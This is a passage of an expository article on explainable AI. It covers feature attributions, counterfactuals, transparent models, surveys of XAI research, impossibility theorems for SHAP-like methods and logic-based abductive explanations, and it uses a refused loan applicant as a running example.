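# Open Challenges in Explainable AI: Formal Theory, Transparent Models and Explanation as Conversation

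## What explainable AI is, and three proposals for reforming it

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that help people understand what a machine-learning model does and why. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit past examples, and nobody writes down the rule that results. Early AI systems worked from logical rules that a person could read. Deep neural networks, which have replaced them in much of the field, pass each input through so many layers of arithmetic that even their developers often cannot explain a particular output. Researchers call such a model a black box.

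Researchers worked on the problem before it was called explainable AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates the rise of the field to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme that funded explanation methods, with users' trust as its main objective. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation the same year, and many researchers read it as granting people a "right to explanation" when an algorithm makes a decision about them.

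### One refused application

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, and refuses anyone whose estimate falls below 60 per cent. One applicant has three late payments, uses 45 per cent of her credit limit, and holds four accounts in good standing with an average age of two years. The model's estimate for her is 55 per cent, so the bank turns her down. The numbers are hypothetical, but the features resemble those that Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, lists for models used by the American credit-scoring company FICO.

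A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. If the average applicant has an estimate of 75 per cent, the attribution might assign this applicant minus 14 points for the late payments, minus 9 for her credit use, minus 2 for the young accounts and plus 5 for the accounts in good standing. The scores add up to minus 20 points, the difference between her estimate and the average. SHAP, a widely used attribution method based on Shapley values from game theory, guarantees that the scores add up in this way. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the black box's outputs for applications close to hers and takes the scores from that model. Both methods show her which entries counted against her, but not how much any of them would have to change for a different outcome.

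A counterfactual explanation answers that question directly. It is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Write *x* for her application, *f*(*x*) for the model's estimate and *d* for a measure of how much two applications differ. The task is then to find an altered application *x′* that

minimises *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) ≥ 0.60.

The result might be that the bank would have lent to her if she had been using 38 per cent of her available credit. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it on the altered application. Other changes, such as one fewer late payment, would also have led to approval, and the choice of *d* determines which changes she hears about. Following the advice would not necessarily make her a better borrower. Lipton points out that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit without changing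 their spending.

The bank could also have used a different kind of model from the start, such as a table that adds and subtracts points. The table might subtract two points for each late payment, three for credit use above 40 per cent and one for accounts younger than three years on average, and add one point for each account in good standing. The bank would grant the loan at a score of −4 or above. The applicant's score is −6 − 3 − 1 + 4 = −6. She can redo this sum herself, and if one of the late payments is a clerical error, she can show that her correct score is −4 and that the bank should have lent to her. Real lenders use similar models. According to Lipton, FICO fits its credit models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability, and the company cites interpretability as a reason.

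The attribution and the counterfactual are post-hoc explanations, accounts of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. The points table is a transparent model, one whose decision logic is explicit and small enough for a person to follow. Other writers call such models inherently interpretable or glass-box, and usage is loose enough to cause confusion. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) complain in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that review papers have failed to separate explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model, and say that even they find the literature hard to follow as a result.

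Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes or does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. If the black box relied on the applicant's postcode, an attribution that listed her late payments as the cause would be plausible but unfaithful, and she would have no way to tell. The points table avoids this problem because it is both the model and the explanation.

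A faithful attribution can still mislead a loan applicant about the world. Afroogh and colleagues describe a loan model in which age has no relation to default but still receives a high score. Suppose recorded savings equal *t* + *a*, where *t* is thrift, which predicts repayment, and *a* is an effect of age, which does not predict repayment. A good model will subtract *a* to recover *t*, so age matters a great deal to the calculation. An attribution that shows this is correct about the model, but the applicant will probably conclude that people of her age default more often. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

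### How the agenda formed

By 2016 many papers were claiming that one type of model was interpretable and another was not, usually without defining the term. Lipton argued that either everyone agreed on its meaning but no one had written it down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". After surveying the literature, he concluded that it was ill-defined. The demands for interpretability all involved a gap between the score that training optimises and what people want from the model in use. In one of his examples, a model that predicted death from pneumonia assigned asthmatic patients a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because asthmatics received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away from them.

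Lipton argued that transparency covers several properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning. The training algorithm can also be transparent, for example if mathematicians can prove that it arrives at a unique solution. A person can simulate the points table above, which has four entries, but could not simulate one with four hundred. Lipton therefore denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, as a large one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also warned against reading too much into a model's weights. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

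Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, were more concerned with testing. They defined interpretability broadly, as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms, and objected that researchers were judging it by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They also argued that not every system needs to explain its decisions. A machine that sorts letters by postal code doesn't, because its errors have minor consequences or because long use has shown that it works. Explanation becomes necessary when people have not fully specified what they want. A bank that wants a fair model, for example, may be unable to list every form of unfairness in advance, and an explanation gives someone a chance to notice one that is missing from the list.

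Doshi-Velez and Kim's main contribution was a scheme of three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, experts perform the real task. For example, lawyers might examine actual loan refusals with and without explanations, while the experimenter counts the cases of discrimination they find. Human-grounded evaluation uses laypeople and simplified tasks. Participants might see an explanation and an application, then predict the model's output or say what change would reverse a refusal. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of features in a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted this level mainly where earlier experiments with people had already validated the proxy. To find out which proxies are valid, they proposed a large matrix of tasks and methods, with each cell recording a method's performance on a real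 task. They conceded that filling it would be expensive.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) treats both papers as responses to the same lack of consensus and rigour, and adds its own recommendations for running the experiments. Two other works of the period took different directions. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought in the social sciences, including the idea that explaining is a dialogue between two parties. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) still builds on that idea. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called for models that are interpretable in the first place.

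This literature contains three proposals for reforming the field. The first is to replace intuition with definitions and proofs, so that a theorem or an experiment can refute a claim about an explanation method. The second is to build models that people can read directly, instead of adding explanations to black boxes afterwards. The third is to treat an explanation as a conversation, in which the person receiving it (the explainee) can say what puzzles her and ask again.

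### Two surveys of the field

The manifesto *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, by Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2024), sets out 28 open problems in nine categories. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and eight colleagues, including Rudin, argue in *Position* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), that research should put foundations ahead of ad hoc methods. They support this with two surveys of how the field works. The idea grew out of a workshop that Srinivas and several co-authors organised in 2023 specifically for practical applications of explainable AI. Srinivas (2026) recalls in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that surprisingly few people submitted any.

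For the literature survey, they used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each of 617 explainability papers claimed, but not to judge whether the claims were sound. The papers came from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. They give the period as 2023–2024, though their table of results also has a column for ICLR 2025. In 77 per cent of the papers, the main contribution was a new method. Only 11 per cent formally defined explainability or interpretability, and 11 per cent reported a study with users, while 56 per cent tested faithfulness.

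Moshkovitz and colleagues checked the procedure by answering 25 randomly chosen paper-and-question pairs themselves, and agreed with the language model on 22 of them (88 per cent). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 95 per cent. That much error is unlikely to change the finding that most papers propose methods, but it could considerably change the two figures of 11 per cent. A smaller analysis of two conferences from 2025 gives those figures some support. Formal definitions were even rarer there, appearing in none of the computer-vision papers and 4 per cent of the language-processing papers, while user studies appeared in 19 per cent of each.

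The complete table also shows roughly how far each of the three reforms has spread. Besides the 11 per cent of papers with formal definitions, 18 per cent claimed to study interactive explanations, and 50 per cent claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction. The 50 per cent is surprising, because only 25 per cent claimed to be mainly about post-hoc explanation of black boxes, the practice that Moshkovitz and colleagues chiefly criticise. Transparent models may be more popular than the critics suppose, but it seems at least as likely that many authors describe models as "interpretable" when no person could follow them.

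In the other survey, 43 researchers and practitioners described a recent project. The main results exclude nine who had worked only with transparent models, leaving 34. Fifteen of these (44.1 per cent) said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had found it hard to explain the results to end users. Feature attribution was the most common approach, at 70.6 per cent, but its users named 16 different techniques. More than half had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29.4 per cent cited rigorous research behind it. Even so, about three-quarters thought the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately.

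The sample is small and self-selected, and 70.6 per cent of respondents work in academia, so it provides little evidence about banks or hospitals. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. All nine users of transparent models reported significant or moderate help, but three of them said they had not known how to check explanation quality. Nine users are too few to support firm conclusions. A transparent model's explanations are automatically faithful, but that does not show whether they are good for their purpose.

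The paper derives four challenges from these results, concerning definitions, properties, evaluations and applications, and all four affect the refused applicant. Researchers have not agreed on a formal standard for what a feature score should mean. LIME requires its user to decide which altered applications count as close to hers, and nobody has specified what aspect of the explanation that decision controls, so two analysts could give her different scores without either making a mistake. An explanation usually has to be faithful to the model, but faithfulness is seldom enough. A counterfactual showing that she would be accepted if she were ten years older might describe the model exactly and still be of no use to her. Researchers also test faithfulness in several ways, such as scrambling the model's parameters or retraining it without the supposedly important features, and the same explanation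 method can pass one test and fail another.

On evaluation, Moshkovitz and colleagues would accept an automatic measure only after experiments have shown that it predicts how well people do at a particular task. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for something similar nine years earlier. The challenge about applications concerns how people use an explanation once they have it. An engineer at the bank can retrain the model. A credit officer may want to impose a rule on the model but lack the authority to retrain it, and the applicant can at most dispute an entry in her file. Most methods display information about the model without specifying what each of these people should do with it.

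One objection is that methods usually come before theory in machine learning. Engineers built deep neural networks that worked long before anyone could explain why, and explainable AI might mature in the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions improved on benchmarks that everyone could inspect. They argue that explainable AI has no such signal, so more methods will add to the confusion. This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it supports the challenge of evaluation much better than the other three. Deep learning progressed on images with an agreed test, the ImageNet classification contest, and without a formal definition of what it is to recognise an object. Srinivas hopes for an equivalent of ImageNet in explainable AI. If the field should follow that example, evaluation matters most, and formal definitions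 matter to the extent that evaluation depends on them. Moshkovitz and colleagues leave room for this reading, since they do not equate foundations with theorems or ask anyone to stop developing methods.

### The case for giving up on explanation

Afroogh and colleagues think repairing explainable AI is the wrong aim. They criticize only post-hoc explanations of complex models that are meant to help end users trust a system to the right degree, which is a narrower target than their title suggests. They exempt transparent models and accept that attribution methods help developers find bugs, but they argue that explanations have a poor record with end users. They cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased model with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. As they report it, this result shows that the explanations failed to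 protect clinicians from a bad model, not that the explanations caused the drop in accuracy.

Afroogh and colleagues also offer a logical argument about the many post-hoc methods that explain a black box *M*₁ with a simpler proxy model *M*₂. If *M*₂ matches *M*₁ completely and faithfully, then *M*₁ was understandable all along and the proxy is unnecessary. Otherwise, the relation between the two is itself opaque and needs a further model *M*₃, which raises the same question, and so on without end. They compare this to Russell's paradox in set theory.

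The comparison with Russell's paradox is overstated. Russell derived a contradiction, but the paper presents only a dilemma, and both sides of it leave a way out. A proxy that made a black box fully intelligible would have done its job, even if nobody needed it afterwards. An incomplete proxy does not automatically require another model to explain it, because one can measure how often it disagrees with the black box and decide whether that is good enough for the purpose. The counterfactual for the loan applicant needs no proxy at all. The conclusion is also partly assumed in the premises, because the paper's glossary defines explainable AI so that its explanations must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

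Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing explanations for end users with four lines of work. In the central one, interactive AI, experts in each field would test a system's outputs, certify its performance and keep auditing it. Laypeople would then rely on the certified outputs as patients rely on a prescription. They note that doctors gave acetaminophen safely for decades while nobody fully understood how it worked. The second, AI epistemology, would work out when a model's output counts as scientific knowledge. The third, user-sensible AI, would adapt systems to particular groups, such as children or patients, with professionals as go-betweens. The last, model-centred interpretability, would keep the technical study of models for developers but drop the claim that this study explains anything about the world.

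They also reject a compromise in which experts would check the explanations, because they say an expert who approves an unfaithful explanation lends her authority to misinformation. They acknowledge that their own plan has drawbacks, including delays while experts are in short supply, the biases of the professions involved, and the risk that powerful interests take over the certifying bodies.

The two 2026 papers both regard current post-hoc methods as unreliable and favour transparent models where these perform well enough. They disagree about whether end users need their own explanations, and here the loan case counts against Afroogh and colleagues. The applicant would learn from certification that the bank's model is right about most people, but not whether it was right about her or which entry in her file to dispute. A professional intermediary who could not see into the model either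 could not help her. The analogy with medicine is also weaker here, because a patient who does badly on a drug will usually notice, while an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid.

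## A proof that popular feature scores can fail

An applicant who learns that her credit use took nine points off her estimate will probably infer that lower credit use would have raised it. Researchers make similar inferences. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, a medical study that explains its predictions with Shapley values, takes a positive score to mean that the feature generally increases the predicted risk and a negative score to mean that it generally decreases it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for SHAP and many similar methods, such inferences can be no better than random guessing. Their theorem fits the first reform, which is to base claims about explanation methods on definitions and proofs.

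### Completeness and linearity

The theorem applies to every attribution method that has two properties. Write *f* for the model, *x* for an input with *d* features and Φⱼ for the score of feature *j*. The methods compare *x* with a baseline, which may be a single reference input or a whole distribution, such as the bank's past applicants. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline:

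Φ₁ + … + Φ_d = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)],

where *X* is a random draw from the baseline. Completeness is the reason the refused applicant's four scores came to minus 20 points. Users like it because it puts the scores on roughly the same scale as the output.

Linearity concerns additive models, *f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*_d(*x*_d), in which each feature contributes separately. A method is linear if it gives feature *j* in such a model the same score it would give if *f*ⱼ were the whole model. A method with both properties must give feature *j* of an additive model the score *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − E[*f*ⱼ(*X*ⱼ)].

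SHAP, in its most widely used version, starts from the model's average output over past applicants, E[*f*(*X*)]. It then fixes the applicant's features at their actual values one at a time, filling in the rest from randomly chosen past applicants, and records how much each step changes the average output. A feature's score is the average change it makes over all possible orders. In every order the changes add up to *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)], so the scores are complete. In an additive model, fixing feature *j* changes the average by the same amount in any order, which makes SHAP linear.

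Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues designed for neural networks, follows a straight line from a baseline input *x′* to *x*. It adds up the model's slope with respect to each feature along the way and multiplies the result by the distance that the feature travels:

Φⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x′*ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ (*x′* + *t*(*x* − *x′*)) d*t*.

The method is complete because the changes along the line must add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*). It is linear because, in an additive model, the slope with respect to *x*ⱼ depends only on *f*ⱼ. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* summarises the axioms its inventors used to defend it. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must receive a non-zero score. Two networks that give the same output on every input must also receive identical attributions, however differently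 they are built. A method can meet both of these sensible requirements and still leave its user unsure how the model behaves.

### The scores as evidence

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the scores as evidence in a hypothesis test. The user sees only the scores and must choose between two claims about how the model behaves near one input. For example, H₀ might be that a slight increase in the applicant's credit use lowers her estimate, and H₁ that it raises the estimate. The user can apply any decision rule, including a partly random one. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that the user chooses H₁ when H₁ is true, and its specificity is the probability that the user chooses H₀ when H₀ is true. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule is least likely to choose correctly.

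Someone who ignores the scores and chooses H₁ with probability *p* has sensitivity *p* and specificity 1 − *p*. The theorem is that no rule based on complete and linear scores can beat this trade-off:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If a rule detects every kind of rising model at least 90 per cent of the time, its error rate reaches 90 per cent on some falling model or approaches 90 per cent over a series of them.

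The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine a given behaviour near *x* with many different behaviours elsewhere, which neural networks easily satisfy. Second, some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of *x* that the two claims describe.

The proof changes the model only where its output has no bearing on the user's question. Suppose a one-feature model's output rises near *x*. Raising or lowering its output farther away leaves *f*(*x*) and the local behaviour unchanged but moves the baseline average, so the score *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)] can take any value. A second model, whose output falls near *x*, can be changed in the same way until its score matches the first model's. The user then cannot tell from the score which model she has. If her rule chooses H₁ with probability *p* when she sees this score, she is right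 about the rising model with probability *p* and about the falling model with probability 1 − *p*.

With several features, the proof uses additive models. Completeness alone would constrain only the sum of the scores, but linearity splits the problem into *d* problems with one feature each, and completeness fixes the score in each of them. The same alteration then works for each feature separately.

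### A function with the wrong sign

A small example, based on a construction in the paper, needs no artificial alteration. The model is *f*(*x*) = 2*x*² − *x*, and the user wants to explain its output at *x* = 1, which is *f*(1) = 2 − 1 = 1. The baseline is +√0.75 or −√0.75 with equal probability. On the baseline, *x*² is always 0.75 and *x* averages zero, so the average output is 2 × 0.75 − 0 = 1.5. The model has only one feature, so every complete method must give it the score 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

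The slope of *f* is 4*x* − 1, which is +3 at *x* = 1. Raising *x* to 1.1 increases the output from 1 to 1.32, and reducing it to 0.9 lowers the output to 0.72. But on the usual reading of the score, the feature is pulling the output down, so someone who wanted a higher output would reduce *x*.

The straight line *g*(*x*) = 1.5 − 0.5*x* also has an output of 1 at *x* = 1 and a baseline average of 1.5, so its score is also −0.5, but its output does fall as *x* rises. A user who knew the score, the output and the baseline could not tell *f* from *g*. In both cases the score correctly gives the difference between the output and the baseline average, but it does not show whether the output rises or falls as *x* increases.

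The sign also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the single input zero, *f* outputs 0 there and the score at *x* = 1 becomes +1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) generalises this point in a taxonomy of these methods, each of which defines importance through a choice of reference, path or perturbation. The paper recommends that researchers report these assumptions with the scores.

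### Tests on trained networks

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether ordinary training ever produces such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on trained networks, using two tasks. In the recourse task, the user wants to know how to change a feature to get a better output. In the spurious-feature task, she wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a feature it should ignore.

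SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, which are the model's slopes at the input, did better in some tests. So did LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly perturbed copies of the input. In other tests, no method was very useful.

The proof shows why gradients can have an advantage. A gradient depends only on the model's behaviour very close to *x*. In the example above, it is +3, which correctly answers the question about direction. Gradients are not complete, which helps them on this question.

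### Why explanation methods disagree

Practitioners had noticed problems with explanation methods before the theorem appeared. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists, 84 per cent of whom said that in their daily work they encountered methods giving conflicting explanations of the same output. The researchers also proposed ways to measure disagreement, and examined how often it occurs and how practitioners resolve it.

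The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. In the example, a complete method gives −0.5 and the gradient gives +3, and both numbers are correct. Two complete and linear methods can also disagree when features interact. Take *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁*x*₂² at the point (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. The output is zero unless both features are present, so SHAP divides the total of 1 equally and gives each feature 1/2. Integrated Gradients gives the first feature 1/3 and the second 2/3, because the output is more sensitive to the squared feature along the straight line from the baseline to the point. Completeness and linearity don't favour either division.

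*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with the amount of disagreement as an adjustable part of training. Practitioners could then avoid having to choose between two rankings, but agreement is not evidence that the explanations are useful. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on additive models, which the impossibility proof uses.

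Explanations from the same method can also differ when the model is retrained. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found only a moderate correlation (0.52 on average) between the attribution maps of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.57, for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the signal should matter. The study cites the axiom that equivalent networks should receive the same attributions, but that axiom covers only networks that give the same output on every input. Two equally accurate networks may reach their results in different ways, so the maps may be faithful to networks that differ. Even then, the maps would be less useful to a cardiologist who hoped to learn about the heart from them.

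*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, turns this problem into a second impossibility result. Suppose two features are strongly correlated, and two equally good models rely on them in opposite proportions. A faithful ranking must put the first feature on top for one model and the second on top for the other, while a stable ranking must be the same for both models. A ranking that places one feature above the other therefore can't be both faithful and stable. The preprint proves this in four lines and checks the proof with Lean 4, software that verifies proofs. The check guarantees the logic, but whether a given bank's features are correlated in this way is an empirical question. The preprint suggests averaging the scores over an ensemble of models, though the averages don't describe any single model exactly.

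### How far the theorem reaches

The result of Bilodeau and colleagues shows what can happen in a rich class of models, and how far it applies depends on what the user already knows. If she knows that the model is a straight line and how her own value compares with the average, SHAP's score reveals the direction of a feature's effect. The proof is also weaker if nearly all of the baseline lies close to the input. Suppose that only 1 per cent of it lies outside the neighbourhood and that the model's output is a probability between 0 and 1. Changing the model outside the neighbourhood can then move the baseline average by at most 0.01, so such changes alone could not produce a large score.

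The theorem does not apply to methods that lack completeness or linearity. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but rejects completeness as too restrictive, and builds its attributions up from very simple functions. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method that scores the internal components of language models, has neither property. It only compares scores with one another, so adding the same constant to all of them changes their sum but does not affect what the method computes. Falling outside the theorem does not guarantee that a method's scores are reliable, since a method that assigned scores at random would also fall outside it.

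The theorem concerns questions about the model, but people often have questions about the world instead. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and counterfactual explanations all give weight to suppressor variables, such as age in the loan model that Afroogh and colleagues describe. Critics who start from formal logic also object that Shapley values can misrank features even when explaining the model.

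### Guarantees under added assumptions

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) investigates how much a user has to know in advance for an explanation to be informative. It represents her prior knowledge as a class of functions that includes the model. Once she sees the model's output at *x*, she can rule out every function that gives a different output there, and an explanation should let her rule out more. The paper measures this with Rademacher complexity, which is how well, on average, the best function in a class can fit labels assigned by coin toss. An explanation is informative if the functions that remain after it have lower Rademacher complexity than those that remained after she saw the output alone.

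The definition excludes some explanations that would pass other tests. For example, repeating the model's output as its own "explanation" is perfectly faithful, but it doesn't help the user rule out any more functions.

The results also show that a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, because the function could change direction immediately beyond the point she asked about. For example, if a nearly straight line has tiny, steep ripples, its slope at one point reflects the ripple rather than the line. Gradients become informative when both the model's steepness and the rate at which its slope changes are limited. Counterfactual explanations are uninformative on the same broad class of differentiable functions. The usual algorithms search for any nearby input with a different outcome, and finding one reveals little about the rest of the neighbourhood.

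SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP scores at *x* depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with *x*. A tree with arbitrarily small regions can satisfy those constraints and still have almost any output at other points. The same holds for additive models whose components are deep trees, even though SHAP recovers each component's contribution at *x* exactly. For trees with a fixed maximum depth, SHAP is informative. This guarantee is modest because the definition counts any reduction in complexity, however slight, so the user may still be unable to answer the question she cares about.

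The earlier function, 2*x*² − *x*, shows how a stronger assumption can settle a particular question. Its slope changes by 4 for each unit of *x*. If the user knows that the slope never changes faster than this and that it is 3 at *x* = 1, then reducing *x* by any amount less than 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 must lower the output. The limit is exact, because reducing *x* by 1.5, to −0.5, returns the output to 1. Günther and colleagues suggest a similar approach for models whose curvature has no known limit, in which the explanation would come with a radius within which it changes only slowly. This is enough to make gradients informative for functions of limited steepness, but someone has to examine the model around *x* to establish the radius.

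SHAP does better on the question of which features can be safely discarded, though not in the way it is often used. Scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over a whole dataset and drop the features with small averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) first shows that this is unsafe, by constructing a function on ring-shaped data that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP score is zero at every data point. SHAP mixes feature values from different data points, so it also evaluates the function at points off the ring, where a designer can choose outputs that cancel the score.

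To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the scores, which includes those combinations in the average. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and a feature's average absolute score on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature approximates the model on that distribution with a mean squared error below *d*²ε. They prove a similar bound for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, with an extra term for sampling error. For *d* = 10 features and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01. For 100 features it is 1, which guarantees nothing for outputs between 0 and 1.

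This does not contradict the impossibility theorem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use scores from many inputs to decide whether a feature matters anywhere, whereas the refused applicant has the scores for only one input and wants to know what the model would decide for similar inputs.

### Asking the model directly

For a question like hers, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. The bank can check whether lower credit use would help by recomputing the estimate at 44 per cent, 43 per cent and so on, leaving the rest of her application unchanged. It can check whether the model is sensitive to her postcode by trying other postcodes. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this simple procedure can outperform elaborate attribution methods.

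Querying also requires assumptions about how common the misbehaviour is, since a model could in principle misbehave between any two inputs that someone tries. If the misbehaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of the neighbourhood, *n* random queries will find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1 per cent, 230 queries give a 90 per cent chance. For *p* = 0.01 per cent, the same chance requires about 23,000 queries. A bank can easily run that many on its own model, but the applicant usually cannot run any, so she depends on the bank to run the right queries for her.

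## Explanations with a logical guarantee

Random queries can miss a rare exception, however many the bank runs. Researchers with a background in formal logic want proof that an explanation has no exceptions. They look for a set of features whose present values guarantee the model's output, whatever values the other features take. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) illustrates such explanations with a small decision tree, then uses the same tree to argue against Shapley values.

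The tree has four features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of features 2, 3 and 4 is 1, and 0 otherwise, so three of the sixteen possible inputs give 1 and thirteen give 0. The task is to explain why it outputs 0 for (0, 0, 0, 0).

### Sufficient sets and change sets

Write *f* for the model and *x* for the input. A set of features *A* is an abductive explanation if it meets two conditions. The first is that *A* is sufficient for the output:

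for every input *x′*, if *x′*ⱼ = *x*ⱼ for all *j* in *A*, then *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*).

The second is that *A* is minimal, so that removing any one feature makes it insufficient. An abductive explanation amounts to an if-then rule with no unnecessary conditions. It need not be the shortest such rule, since another set with fewer features may also be sufficient and minimal.

For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the set {2, 3, 4} is sufficient because when those three features are 0, the output is 0 for either value of feature 1. The set is also minimal. If feature 4 were free to vary, for example, the input could be (0, 0, 0, 1), for which the output is 1. By the same reasoning, every sufficient set must contain features 2, 3 and 4, so {2, 3, 4} is the only abductive explanation.

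Its counterpart is a smallest set of features whose change can alter the output. A set *C* is a change set of this kind if

some input *x′* has *x′*ⱼ = *x*ⱼ for all *j* outside *C*, and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*),

and no smaller set within *C* would do. Logicians call it a contrastive explanation, because it answers the question of why the output was not a different one, and people often ask for explanations in that form. A change set names the features to alter, while a counterfactual explanation also gives their new values. In the tree, {2}, {3} and {4} are the change sets, since raising any one of these features to 1 turns the output to 1. Changing feature 1 alone has no effect.

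The two kinds of explanation determine each other. Every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the change sets, meaning that it contains at least one feature from each and that removing any of its features would break this property. If a set *A* shares no feature with some change set, one can hold *A* fixed, alter the change set and get a different output, so *A* is not sufficient. Conversely, if *A* shares a feature with every change set, the features outside *A* don't include a whole change set, so changing them can't alter the output. The change sets are likewise the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations. Marques-Silva and Huang trace the idea to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults.

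The tree is a simple case because a set that hits {2}, {3} and {4} must contain all three features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) includes a second four-feature function, which has two abductive explanations for one of its inputs, {1, 2} and {2, 4}. Feature 2 alone hits both explanations, and so do features 1 and 4 together, so the change sets are {2} and {1, 4}. Programs that list explanations use this relation to get one kind from the other.

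A feature is relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. Because of the duality, the relevant features are also exactly those that belong to at least one change set. Feature 1 of the tree appears in no abductive explanation or change set, so it is irrelevant to the output for (0, 0, 0, 0).

### Shapley values for the same tree

SHAP's procedure of fixing the features in every possible order has a compact formula. With *d* features, the exact score of feature *j* is

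Φⱼ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not contain *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output over the inputs that agree with *x* on *S*. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*. Marques-Silva and Huang weight all sixteen inputs equally in the averages.

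With no features fixed, the tree's average output is 3/16. Fixing feature 1 at 0 raises it to 3/8, a gain of 3/16. If one or two of the other features are already at 0, fixing feature 1 raises the average by 1/4, from 1/4 to 1/2. If all three are already at 0, the output is certain to be 0 and feature 1 makes no difference. Feature 1 comes first, second, third or last in equally many orders, so its score is

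Φ₁ = (3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0) / 4 = 11/64 ≈ 0.172.

The same calculation gives features 2, 3 and 4 a score of −23/192 each, or about −0.120. The four scores add up to 0 − 3/16, as completeness requires. However, the irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value.

To see how often this happens, Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 61.7 per cent of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one for at least one of the function's sixteen inputs. In 1.9 per cent, an irrelevant feature had the largest score for at least one input, as in the tree. The rates are lower when one counts inputs instead of functions. By the paper's totals, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for about 10 per cent of all inputs and had the largest score for 0.16 per cent. These functions also do not resemble a sample of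 trained models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that functions with such problems exist for any number of features above two or three, but it does not prove that training is likely to produce them.

### The dispute over irrelevant features

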